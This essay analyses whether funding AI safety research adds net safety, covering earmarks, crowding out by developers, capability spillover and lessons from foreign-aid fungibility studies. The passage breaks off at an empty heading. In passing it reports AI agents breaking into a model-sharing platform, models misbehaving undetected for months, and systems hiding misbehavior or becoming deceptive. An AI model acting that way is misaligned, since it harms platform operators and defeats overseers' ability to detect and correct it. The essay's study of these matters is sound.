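# Does Subsidizing AI Safety Research Shift the Balance? Fungibility, Crowding Out and Capability Spillover

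## What a safety subsidy is meant to change

AI safety research is work on making AI systems less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what its makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model), evaluation and monitoring. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Developers (the companies that train the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) do both.

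Governments, foundations and companies also subsidize safety research, meaning that they support it with money, computing power, data or staff time from outside a developer's own research budget. A subsidy is meant to produce more safety research than there would otherwise be, but a developer may spend less on safety because somebody else is now paying for it, or a recipient may use free computing power for other work. Even if the research goes as planned, it may make AI more capable as well as safer.

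### Funders, grantees and forms of support

The main philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. Most of its grantees are outside the AI developers. One, the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

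AI developers and outside funders overlap. OpenAI, a developer, gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a global research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Philanthropic funding also depends partly on developers' financial success. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the field's established donors are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in AI company valuations would squeeze developers' safety budgets and outside funding at once.

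The simplest form of support is a cash grant. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, by the new alignment research organization Resolution, describes the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. The base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

A compute credit is a fixed allowance of computing or model use. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 of credit on Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models (training an existing model further), to people doing safety research on models with downloadable weights. The chipmaker Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*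 (2026). Cloud companies in the UK will provide this as computing capacity, not grant payments, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

Credits once paid only for experiments, but they can now also pay for some of the thinking. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on methods for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and recovered 23% of the performance gap that the weak supervision had left. Agents running Anthropic's model Claude recovered 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined research time, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

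Donated labor is harder to price. The UK AI Security Institute offers grantees the time of its own alignment researchers, who help shape a project and then act as a sounding board (*The Alignment Project*). Anthropic gives its four-month fellows mentoring from its research staff, a weekly stipend of $3,850 and about $15,000 a month of computing (Almeida 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). When the mentor is a safety researcher, the time comes out of other safety work, so the donation adds research only if the mentoring leads to more research than the mentor would have done in that time.

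The maker of a public dataset pays for it once, and then anyone can use it. Anthropic cites two such resources for alignment work, the benchmarks MASK, for deception, and HarmBench, for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

A discount lowers the price of each additional unit of research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a one-year plan that offers academic and nonprofit laboratories free standard subscriptions and premium ones at $15 a month. The plan is open to scientists in general, so safety researchers are only some of those who benefit.

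A matching grant also lowers the price, since the funder promises a set amount for every dollar that somebody else contributes. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project resembles a matching grant. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the company paying into a fund of over £27 million alongside public, philanthropic and industry backers, but it announces no condition tying OpenAI's payment to theirs. Co-funding of this kind gives the other backers no extra reason to contribute.

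### Counterfactual and additionality

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the subsidy. Additionality is the share of the subsidy that pays for research nobody would otherwise have done. If a funder gives a laboratory $1 million for research and the laboratory would have raised $600,000 of that elsewhere, additionality is 40%, however good the research is.

Under the terms in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, a successful applicant working on safety usually receives $1,000 of credit for using Anthropic's models. Applicants who cannot wait for the monthly review can buy credits in the meantime. The credit lets a student who could not have paid run experiments that would not otherwise have happened, but a well-funded group that would have bought the same usage runs the same experiments and has $1,000 left over.

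OpenAI says its $7.5 million "increases the number of already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the Alignment Project can fund in the current round. This is believable, because the institute already had a pool of proposals that had been through expert review. But the money may add less alignment research overall than this suggests. Without it, another backer might have filled the gap, some of the applicants might have done the work on other grants, or OpenAI might have spent the money on its own alignment team, a possibility the company does not discuss.

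Timing also complicates the counterfactual. Coefficient Giving argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so resources are worth more today than in two years. If another donor would have funded the same project in 2028, a grant in 2026 adds nothing in the long run but produces the results two years sooner. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the funder wanted to change.

### Three meanings of "the balance"

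Funders often talk of the balance between safety and capabilities, and they can mean quite different things by it.

One is the amount of safety research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports the Alignment Project's first round as 60 awards and £27 million in total funding. Amounts are easy to count, at least for the funder. Coefficient Giving treats the dollars it commits as only a proxy for progress.

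Another aim is to raise safety's share of all AI research. Resolution wants its alignment work to compete with the developers on more equal terms, and complains about the enormous difference in capital between developers and nonprofits. Safety's share can fall even while its budget grows, if spending on other AI research grows faster.

The remaining meaning is timing, or whether safety results arrive before anyone needs them. The UK government launched the Alignment Project to help safety "keep pace" with capabilities, a phrase that covers both share and timing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) study what happens as AI takes over parts of AI research, and they stress that the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Automation might speed up both safety and capabilities research, but safety could be harder to accelerate because it is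 harder to measure. If a system hides its misbehavior, it is difficult to tell whether safety is improving. They recommend that companies track the two rates separately, through staff surveys and tests of how well AI does each kind of research. They note that it is currently unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams.

A subsidy can achieve one of these aims and fail at another, as an invented example shows. Suppose the world does 10 units of safety research and 100 of capability research a year. A certain safety method needs 50 more units of safety research, and the dangerous capability it has to contain needs 500 more units of capability research, so both are five years away. A subsidy then raises safety research to 15 units a year and, through its side effects, capability research to 160. The amount of safety research rises by half, but its share of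 the total falls from 9.1% to 8.6%, and the method arrives after three years and four months, about eleven weeks later than the capability. Safety's share can also rise without the method arriving in time. If a subsidy without those side effects doubled safety research to 20 units a year and left capability research at 100, safety's share would rise to 16.7%, but a method that needed 200 units would still take ten years and arrive five years late.

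The concern with relative speed and order goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed "differential technological development" in 2002. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but could influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should therefore try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom's 2019 wording, quoted in *Differential technological development*, refers specifically to technologies that affect existential risk. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* extends the idea to progress of any kind, and *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, explores when and how people could apply it.

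A safety subsidy carries out only half of Bostrom's proposal, because it speeds up safety research without directly slowing capabilities research. It therefore produces differential progress only if safety gains more than capabilities do. Thinking Machines Lab suggests a small-scale experiment that would measure such a difference by fine-tuning a model toward defensive cybersecurity skills, then testing how much the training helped defenders and how much it helped attackers. A funder would like both measurements for a whole grant program, but they are much harder to get at that scale.

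### Crowding out, diversion and capability spillover

Suppose a university laboratory receives cloud credits to build tests for deception in AI models. The gift could end up helping capabilities in three ways, which differ in who changes their behavior and which resource moves.

In crowding out, the developer sees that the university is building deception tests, so it cuts back its own testing team and spends the savings elsewhere. The university laboratory has still done everything it promised, and an audit of its accounts would find nothing wrong.

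In diversion, the grantee redirects part of the gift itself. For example, the laboratory uses some of the credits to train a better coding model. A funder who can see what the credits were used to run has a fair chance of noticing.

Capability spillover happens through shared knowledge, without anyone moving money or changing their behavior. The laboratory builds and publishes its tests, and a developer finds that the same method also helps it train a more useful model. *Safety and General Capabilities*, on the textbook site AI Safety Book, warns that safety research may unintentionally speed up capabilities in this way, and advises researchers to attend to what it calls capabilities externalities. Safety and capabilities are hard to separate. In the site's example, more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, but may also become better at deceiving people.

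### An accounting of the losses

The following accounting is this reference's own device for keeping the three losses separate. It does not come from a published model.

A funder gives G units of support. The grantee diverts a fraction d of it, and the accounting assumes that all of the diverted part goes to capability work. The rest, (1 − d)G, buys safety research. For each unit of safety research that the gift buys, developers cut their own safety spending by c units. They put a fraction k of the money this frees into capabilities, and the remainder goes to things that are neither safety nor capability research. Finally, each net unit of safety research yields s units of capability progress as spillover. This gives:

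Added safety = (1 − c)(1 − d)G

Added capability = dG + kc(1 − d)G + s(1 − c)(1 − d)G

The three terms in the second line are diversion, crowding out and spillover, in that order. The table applies the formulas to G = 100, d = 0.1, c = 0.4, k = 0.8 and s = 0.2. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Formula | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | G | 100 |
| Diverted to capability work | dG | 10 |
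| Safety research the gift buys | (1 − d)G | 90 |
| Developers' cut in their own safety spending | c(1 − d)G | 36 |
| **Added safety** | (1 − c)(1 − d)G | **54** |
| Freed money that goes to capabilities | kc(1 − d)G | 28.8 |
| Spillover from the added safety research | s(1 − c)(1 − d)G | 10.8 |
| **Added capability** | sum of the three capability terms | **49.6** |

Additionality here is 54%, and the gift produces nearly as much capability as safety research. Starting from these values, raising c from 0.4 to 0.5 removes 9 units of safety research and adds 5.4 of capability. Raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 removes 6 units of safety research and adds 5.6 of capability. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.3 also adds 5.4 units of capability but removes no safety research. Spillover therefore matters to a funder who cares about share or timing, but not to one who cares only about the amount of safety research.

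The accounting measures amounts of safety and capability research, but not how much good or harm either does. It also doesn't record when results arrive, so it cannot show whether they come soon enough. Calculating a change in share also requires the totals before the gift. The accounting includes cuts by developers only. Other funders may also cut back when a grantee finds a new backer, but a safety funder that does so will often spend the money on another safety project.

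The value of c can also be negative, if outside money leads developers to spend more of their own on safety, perhaps because a grantee's results give their teams something to build on. With c = −0.2, and assuming developers take 80% of their extra safety spending from capability work, the same gift adds 108 units of safety and only 17.2 of capability. The sign of c therefore matters as well as its size, and economists have studied both in other fields, for research subsidies and for charitable donations.

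## Fungibility and earmarked grants

A funder can earmark a grant for safety research, which means requiring the recipient to spend it on nothing else. Earmarks prevent diversion fairly well, because an auditor can trace what the grant paid for. They do much less to restrict how the recipient spends its other money. A laboratory that already planned to fund some safety research can charge that research to the grant and spend its own money on something else without breaking any condition.

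A grant is fungible to the extent that the recipient can use it as general money. Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop (1998) write in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* that aid for a project the recipient would have undertaken anyway really finances some other expenditure. To find out which, one has to compare the recipient's whole budget with the budget it would have had without the grant.

### A safety-only grant in a laboratory's budget

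Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of its own money and plans to spend 30 on safety research and 70 on other work. It would also spend 30% of any extra money on safety.

A funder now gives the laboratory 20 for safety research only. The laboratory has 120 in all, and would prefer to spend 36 on safety and 84 on other work. It can still do so by adding 16 of its own money to the grant and spending its remaining 84 on other work. A gift of 20 with no conditions would have led to the same budget, so the earmark made no difference.

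If the grant is 50, the laboratory would like to divide its 150 into 45 for safety and 105 for other work, but it has to spend at least 50 on safety. It comes as close as it can by spending none of its own money on safety research. Economists say the earmark binds, meaning that it forces a choice the recipient would not have made. Even so, the earmark adds only 5 units of safety research to what an unrestricted gift of 50 would have produced.

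| Grant | Safety paid by grant | Safety paid by laboratory | Total safety | Other work | Added safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 30 | 70 | – |
| 20, safety only | 20 | 16 | 36 | 84 | 6 |
| 50, safety only | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| 50, unrestricted | 45 | 0 | 45 | 105 | 15 |

The earmark binds only when the grant exceeds what the laboratory would have spent on safety anyway. If a laboratory would spend 30 on safety whatever its budget, the threshold is 30, and a smaller grant adds no safety research. The laboratory in the table spends more on safety as its budget grows, so its threshold is higher, about 43.

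Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, turn the idea into a number. They write φ for the portion of an earmarked grant that the recipient can treat as ordinary revenue. If the recipient would put a share β of any ordinary extra money into the funded activity, a grant of G raises spending on that activity by

(1 − φ)G + φβG

With G = 20 and β = 0.3, a fully fungible grant (φ = 1) adds 6 units of safety research, a half-fungible one (φ = 0.5) adds 13, and a non-fungible one (φ = 0) adds all 20. φ lies between 0 and 1 when the recipient can move only some of its money, for example because of contracts or because its safety researchers can't do other work. The formula applies only while the recipient still pays for some of the activity itself, as the laboratory does with the grant of 20 but not with the grant of 50.

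### Grantees with little money to move

A nonprofit that does only safety research has no other work to move money into. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, awarded in October 2017 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment. The grant was for general support, and an earmark for safety would have added very little. An earmark also wouldn't prevent such a group from saving the money or putting less effort into fundraising, or prevent its other donors from giving elsewhere.

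University groups with mixed projects are harder to classify. A group might have three students working on interpretability and three on faster training methods. A safety grant can pay the interpretability students, which frees the money that paid them before. If that money came from the professor's discretionary fund, the group can use it to hire a fourth student to work on training. If it came from another funder's interpretability grant, the group must spend it on more interpretability work or return it. So the fungibility of a new grant depends on how much of the group's existing safety work is funded by unrestricted money.

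A developer with a safety team comes closest to the laboratory in the example. It has plenty of unrestricted money, it already pays for safety research, and its safety budget may well be larger than any grant it receives. In that case the grant is fungible in principle, and how the developer uses the freed money depends on its incentives.

If a grantee spends nothing on the funded topic, it has no spending to withdraw, so the whole grant adds to work on that topic, at least until the grantee would have started that work anyway. But the topic may be narrower than what the funder cares about. For example, a developer that does no research on detecting deception could accept a grant for it and staff the project with its interpretability researchers. Research on detecting deception would rise by the full amount of the grant, but interpretability research would fall, and total safety research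 might not grow at all.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

The best-known grant from an AI safety funder to a developer was not earmarked. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a wider partnership.

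Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research it funded. Under the partnership, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its safety and governance work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, among other things. Open Philanthropy thought an organization at the frontier could influence how AI turned out far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

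The grant was large for Open Philanthropy but apparently not for OpenAI. It exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, according to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), and was eight times what MIRI received that October. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had significant revenue from other sources and that it was comfortable with the proportion it was providing, but gave no figures.

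An earmark would have changed OpenAI's spending only if OpenAI had otherwise planned to spend less than $10 million a year on safety, and Open Philanthropy's account does not include OpenAI's safety budget. OpenAI might also have raised the same money elsewhere. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one commenter remembers OpenAI's Sam Altman inviting Open Philanthropy to contribute but saying it was fine to decline. If that is right, the $30 million changed little about OpenAI's safety or capabilities research, and the case for the grant rests on what Karnofsky achieved on the board. The discussion credits him with pressing OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but concedes that counterfactual influence on a board is hard to establish.

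Hoffman concluded that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, which Hoffman thought was a safety funder's endorsement. An endorsement can't be restricted to one budget line, so if it helped OpenAI recruit or raise money, it helped the capability teams too.

### Measuring fungibility in foreign aid

Economists have studied fungibility at length in foreign aid, where donors worry that money for schools may end up paying for soldiers. Feyzioglu and colleagues used annual data from 14 developing countries for 1971–90. They estimated how much government spending in each sector rose with each dollar of cheap loans earmarked for that sector, and with each dollar of the government's other money. The loans are fully fungible if the two figures are equal, and not fungible at all if an earmarked dollar raises spending in its sector by a whole dollar.

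| Sector | Rise per earmarked dollar | Rise per ordinary dollar | Estimated φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and communication | $0.92 | $0.10 | 0.09 |
| Energy | $0.36 | $0.01 | 0.65 |
| Agriculture | –$0.05 | $0.03 | 1.08 |

These results are quite noisy. When the economists estimated all the sectors together, φ for education was –2.99 with one set of spending data and 1.57 with another, and a value above 1 makes no literal sense. They had too little data on health to rule anything out. They found no sign that aid was paying for the military.

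The results also depended on which countries were studied. A dollar of aid raised total government spending by 95 cents in the 14 countries, but by only 33 cents in a larger sample of 38, where governments used the rest to lower taxes.

Feyzioglu and colleagues were unsure why money for transport was so much harder to shift to other uses, but they suggested two reasons. Lenders often required the government to pay a significant part of a transport project itself, and such projects are large and hard to divide, so there was little ordinary spending to cut. A grant for one large, indivisible safety project might be hard to shift for the second reason.

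The most widely reported estimate is for health aid. Chunling Lu and colleagues published it in *The Lancet*, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, where most of them worked, summarizes it in *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010). For every dollar of health aid they received, governments moved between 43 cents and $1.14 of their own money out of health. At the upper end, aid would reduce a country's total health spending. Where most aid went to nongovernmental organizations instead, governments' own health spending appeared to rise. The researchers could not trace where the displaced money went.

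David Roodman, an economist who wrote a widely used program for the study's statistical method, doubted that the study had established cause and effect. Aid might lead governments to spend less, or donors might give more to countries whose governments spend little. The Lancet team had tried to rule out the second possibility by using "instruments", variables meant to isolate the effect of aid. Roodman explains in *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (Center for Global Development, 2012) that using many instruments weakens the standard test of whether they are valid. When he reduced the number, the instruments began to fail the test. He accepted that the correlation might be real but objected to the confident claim about its cause.

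Two Stanford researchers, Batniji and Bendavid, raised another challenge in May 2012, arguing that a few outlying data points had driven the original study's result. They withdrew their essay the next month. *Retraction* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) explains that they had reported a model that controlled for fixed differences between countries but had run one that did not. The correct model gave results close to those of the original study.

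In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013) defended the finding on behalf of the IHME group and estimated the displacement at 46 cents per dollar (95% confidence interval 24 to 67 cents). In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, Batniji and Bendavid (2013) now agreed that the association was strong, but stressed that it varied between countries and that some raised their own health spending as aid increased. They suspected that the design of the aid was part of the reason. Aid that extends an existing program may be harder to displace than aid for something the government already pays for.

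The latest evidence suggests a smaller effect. In *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, Federspiel and Borghi (2026) studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. They found that a 1% increase in health aid paid through the public sector was associated with a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending, relative to the size of the economy. At the average levels in their data, that is a fall of very roughly 16 cents per dollar of aid. They found no such fall when the aid bypassed the government, and the result for aid through the public sector did not hold in all of their checks.

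The channel also affects the measurement. *Is foreign aid fungible?* shows that estimates are biased if they combine aid that appears in the government's budget with aid that does not. An outside project that is not in the government's accounts cannot raise the government's recorded spending, so a careless researcher may mistake the lack of an increase for displacement.

Some displacement therefore seems likely when aid passes through the recipient's own budget, though probably much less than dollar for dollar. This is a reason to fund safety research at universities and nonprofits rather than inside developers. But the parallel is imperfect. Federspiel and Borghi suggest that governments don't react to off-budget aid because they may not see it, whereas developers can read the safety research that outsiders publish.

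### Why money often sticks

In the budget example, the laboratory reshuffled its money until the earmark no longer mattered, but real organizations often don't do this. American economists noticed this in the late 1960s when they studied federal grants to state and local governments. In theory, an unconditional grant should affect public spending about as much as an equal rise in residents' incomes, since residents could take most of the grant as lower taxes. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008) reports that an extra dollar of private income raised government spending by 2 to 5 cents, while an extra dollar of grant raised it by 30 cents to a dollar. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect, because money seems to stick where it hits.

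Some of the effect could be measurement error. Researchers may have mistaken matching grants, which lower the price of public services, for lump sums. They may also have left out factors correlated with income, such as residents' willingness to volunteer, and so underestimated the effect of income. Inman considers neither explanation sufficient. Even a generous estimate of the income effect is 15 cents per dollar, below most estimates for grants.

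Other possible explanations are that voters don't know about the grant, or that they keep separate mental accounts for public and private funds. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2009), in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, found such accounts among employees saving for retirement. When the employer decided how to invest its matching contributions, employees ignored those investments in choosing their own. Once employees chose both, they treated the two as a single portfolio.

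Courant, Gramlich and Rubinfeld (1979), in *The Stimulative Effects of Intergovernmental Grants*, thought it obvious why grants raise public spending more than equal increases in residents' income do: officials find it easier to avoid cutting taxes when a grant arrives than to raise them when residents grow richer. Vegh and Vuletin (2016), in *Unsticking the Flypaper Effect Using Distortionary Taxation*, attribute the effect to the economic cost of taxation. They predict that it is stronger where tax rates are higher, and find this pattern in Argentine provinces and Brazilian states. Inman favors a political explanation, that citizens can't write complete contracts with the officials who spend their money. This would fit evidence from New York, where grants raised spending by their full amount in school districts with more than 20,000 students but had about the same effect as income in smaller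 ones.

An AI laboratory has no direct counterpart to taxes, but it does have separate accounts and internal politics. The head of a safety team who wins an outside grant will resist an equal cut to the team's internal budget, and senior managers may decide not to argue. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) reviews studies that found similar behavior in firms, so the effect is not limited to governments.

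A grant's effect on spending may not last, though. The economist Nora Gordon studied Title I, the main federal program for schools with many poor children, using funding changes caused by new census figures. Inman reports that school spending rose by a full dollar per dollar of aid in the first year, but the effect disappeared within three years because districts returned most of the money to taxpayers. The effect persisted in other cases. American states kept spending about 40 cents of each dollar from a tax windfall, and Swedish municipalities spent all of an extra grant. Still, one year may be too early for a safety funder to tell from a developer's budget whether an increase in spending will last.

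### Rules against substitution

Governments have tried to prevent substitution by law. A maintenance-of-effort rule requires the recipient to keep its own spending on the funded activity at or near a past level. A supplement-not-supplant rule forbids the recipient to use the grant for anything it would otherwise have paid for itself. In the example, a maintenance-of-effort rule would hold the laboratory's own safety spending at 30, so a grant of 20 would bring the total to 50. Under a supplement-not-supplant rule, the laboratory would have to show that the research charged to the grant would not have happened without it.

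Title I has both rules. When the program began in 1965, its money came with few conditions. In 1969 two civil rights organizations exposed widespread abuses, and the following year Congress wrote supplement-not-supplant into the law. According to Gordon (2016), in *Increasing Targeting, Flexibility, and Transparency in Title I*, officials presumed that a district was supplanting if it used Title I money for something it bought for other schools with other funds, had bought with other funds in earlier years, or had to provide under state or local law.

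These tests apply to individual purchases, but fungibility concerns the whole budget. A district could pass them by buying things that looked extra, such as an assistant to work with struggling pupils outside class, whether or not this was the best way to help them. In Education Next's *The Best Part of NCLB Reauthorization You've Never Heard Of*, Gordon describes schools buying "interventionists" instead of teachers and avoiding core teaching materials. The rule also did not keep total spending up. Gordon published the finding that Title I's effect on school budgets wore off within three years when the rule had already been law for more than thirty.

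Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), had reached a similar conclusion around 1980. Its *Proposed Changes In Federal Matching And Maintenance Of Effort Requirements* found some form of maintenance-of-effort rule in 39 of the 52 largest federal grant programs. Most were too weak to prevent substitution, partly because they often fixed a level of spending without adjusting it for inflation. Many agencies did not enforce supplement-not-supplant rules at all, since they could not tell what a state or city had intended to spend. GAO recommended dropping those rules and strengthening maintenance of effort. Education Week's *Title I Spending Rules Could Use Updating, Influencial Source Says* (2009) reports that Robert Gordon of the Center for American Progress also wanted to drop supplement-not-supplant, complaining that it made schools "prove what they would have done in the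 absence of federal funding".

A fixed floor would be weaker still at an AI developer, because its budgets grow so quickly. Suppose a developer spends 30 on safety this year and would spend 60 next year without a grant. With a floor of 30, it could accept a grant and cancel the entire planned increase. A floor set as a share of research spending would keep pace with growth better. *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid?* lists a similar measure among the Lancet authors' recommendations, with targets for the share of government spending that goes to health.

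Any such rule depends on figures that outsiders can check. Murray and colleagues list what they would need to measure displacement in health: aid by sector and recipient, government spending by sector, and tax revenue, for every country and year. The equivalent for a developer would be roughly this:

- its own spending on safety research for several years before the grant and every year during it, covering computing and staff as well as cash, with outside support shown separately
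- its total research spending on the same basis, so that a funder can distinguish a cut to safety from a cut to everything
- the definition of safety research behind these figures, including how it divides mixed projects, with no changes along the way
- the safety budget it approved before it knew about the grant, which is the nearest thing to a record of the counterfactual

An auditor would also need access to the underlying accounts, since averages can hide large differences in spending. *Every Dollar Counts* describes districts that could show they treated their schools equally by using average teacher salaries instead of actual ones. Similarly, a developer that reported only the size of its safety team could replace senior researchers with junior ones and appear to have changed nothing.

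In 2015 Congress replaced the three presumptions with a test that does not require guessing at intentions. A district must now show that it distributes state and local money among its schools by a method that ignores Title I funding. A developer could make a similar commitment by publishing its rule for allocating computing and staff to its safety teams, and showing that a team with an outside grant gets the same internal budget as it would without one. This would protect the funded team, but not safety research as a whole, because the developer could still cut every safety team equally.

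A funder must also decide how to penalize a recipient that breaks the rule. GAO thought that taking away the whole grant was too severe and proposed a proportional reduction. The White House budget office objected that this would give recipients a reason to make cuts, and GAO then specified that the grant should fall by the same percentage as the recipient's own spending. With a proportional penalty, the laboratory that spends 30 of its own and receives 20 would lose two-thirds of a unit of grant for every unit it cut, much as if the funder were matching its spending. Whether the penalty is total or proportional, a funder can withhold no more than the grant itself, and a developer that wants to cut its safety spending by more than that can give up the grant.

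## Why AI developers might cut their own safety spending

A rule against substitution binds only developers that have accepted a grant, but developers may also cut their own safety spending when the money goes to a university or a nonprofit. Whether they do depends on why they pay for safety research.

### The commercial-incentive argument

Some people in the AI safety community expect developers to cut their own spending by almost a dollar for each dollar of subsidy, at least on certain kinds of research. They argue that safety work benefits developers commercially by improving their brands and preventing accidents that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. On this view, a developer adds to its safety budget until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities.

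Then a university publishes safety research of the kind the developer was already doing. The developer's models become safer at no cost to it, so the next dollar it spends on safety prevents fewer accidents and now earns less than the next dollar spent on capabilities would. The developer moves money from safety to capabilities until the two returns are equal again.

Suppose a developer has 100 units to spend and always profits most by putting 10% into safety and 90% into capabilities. Outsiders then do 5 units of safety research that it can use exactly like its own. The developer now has the equivalent of 105 units and wants 10.5 units of safety research. It gets 5 free, so it pays for 5.5 and puts 94.5 into capabilities. The outsiders' 5 units have added 0.5 to safety and 4.5 to capabilities, a crowding-out rate of 0.9. The calculation is the same as for the laboratory with the earmarked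 grant of 20, except that this developer has received no money.

More generally, the crowding-out rate for a developer of this kind is

c = v / (v + w)

where v is how much the return on the last unit of safety spending falls when safety research grows by one unit, and w is the same figure for capabilities. In the example v is nine times w. A developer's capability budget is usually much larger than its safety budget, so one more unit hardly changes the return on capabilities. That makes w small and c close to 1.

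Published research frees money at every developer that uses it. If three developers like this one each cut 4.5 units, their safety spending falls by 13.5 units in response to 5 units of outside work. Much of the lost spending would have duplicated research across the three companies, and each company's models still end up slightly safer, but the 13.5 units go into capabilities instead.

People who make this argument apply it to commercially useful work, such as training current models not to take harmful actions, and much less to research that matters mainly for preventing an AI takeover. They also find it plausible that some developers spend money on reducing extinction risk for its own sake. They don't think the freed money matters much while developers' safety budgets are small. They also doubt that funders have made many mistakes by ignoring the effect, because until recently developers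 had little commercial reason to do work relevant to extinction risk. They think that changed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Nor do they conclude that safety jobs at developers are useless. Someone who cares about the underlying problem may do the job better than someone who is trying to improve a visible score, and may stop the company from papering over faults in ways that produce deceptive models. (They have a separate worry, that safety work can suppress useful warning signs.)

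### How closely developers watch the margin

The argument applies only if a developer compares returns and acts on the comparison. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this is realistic. One favorable case is a developer that fully shares safety advocates' concerns but has to hurry because of a competitor. It will choose the measures that reduce risk most for their cost. Another is a developer that cares less about safety but lets its staff choose which concessions it makes to them, up to some total cost. Both developers can be described as having a safety budget that can grow or shrink.

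Often, though, a developer acts to satisfy regulators, outside risk assessors, the public or employees who haven't thought much about the subject. It then chooses whatever satisfies them most cheaply, and Redwood Research argues that the idea of a general safety budget doesn't apply in these cases.

Outside research crowds out a developer's own safety spending only if it satisfies the people that spending was meant to satisfy. If a law requires a developer to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge, a university's research on such tests doesn't remove the obligation. But a developer that mainly wants to look responsible might find it cheaper to praise a nonprofit's research than to fund its own team, and could then cut its spending even though the nonprofit's work had not made its models safer.

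Developers may also have more safety work than they can handle. The AI newsletter Interconnects notes that, by OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident, its models had been misbehaving for months, and the company took weeks to discover some of the hacks. The newsletter attributes this to developers who "continually seem underwater" in the work they think they should be doing. If so, a safety team that learns that outsiders have finished one of its tasks will probably start on the next one, and the developer's safety budget won't fall. But the evidence is limited to one company's problems and a commentator's impression of other developers. Another possible explanation is that the commercial return on closer monitoring seemed too low to justify hiring more people.

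Crowding out doesn't require precise calculation. At an annual budget meeting, a research director may ask why the company should hire three people to build deception tests that a nonprofit already publishes, and approve only one hire. Because developers make rough decisions like this, they respond to outside funding late and unevenly. A small grant may have no effect on their budgets, while a large, well-publicized one may lead a developer to cancel a whole team.

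A developer can easily move the savings to other uses once it decides to. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer whose safety research competes with capability research and paying customers for the same chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that does not suit its needs, so the pool is not perfectly fungible.

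Gan starts with 50% of computing going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If a developer with these shares took one percentage point away from safety and divided it between the other two in proportion, slightly over half would go to capability research. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing it uses, so even if capability research got the full percentage point, it would speed up by only about 1%, while safety research would lose a fifth of its computing. On these numbers, crowding out does more damage through lost safety research than through faster capability research. However, Gan asks where a regulator should find more computing for safety, and the model does not predict what a developer would do with savings.

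### Whether outside results replace inside work

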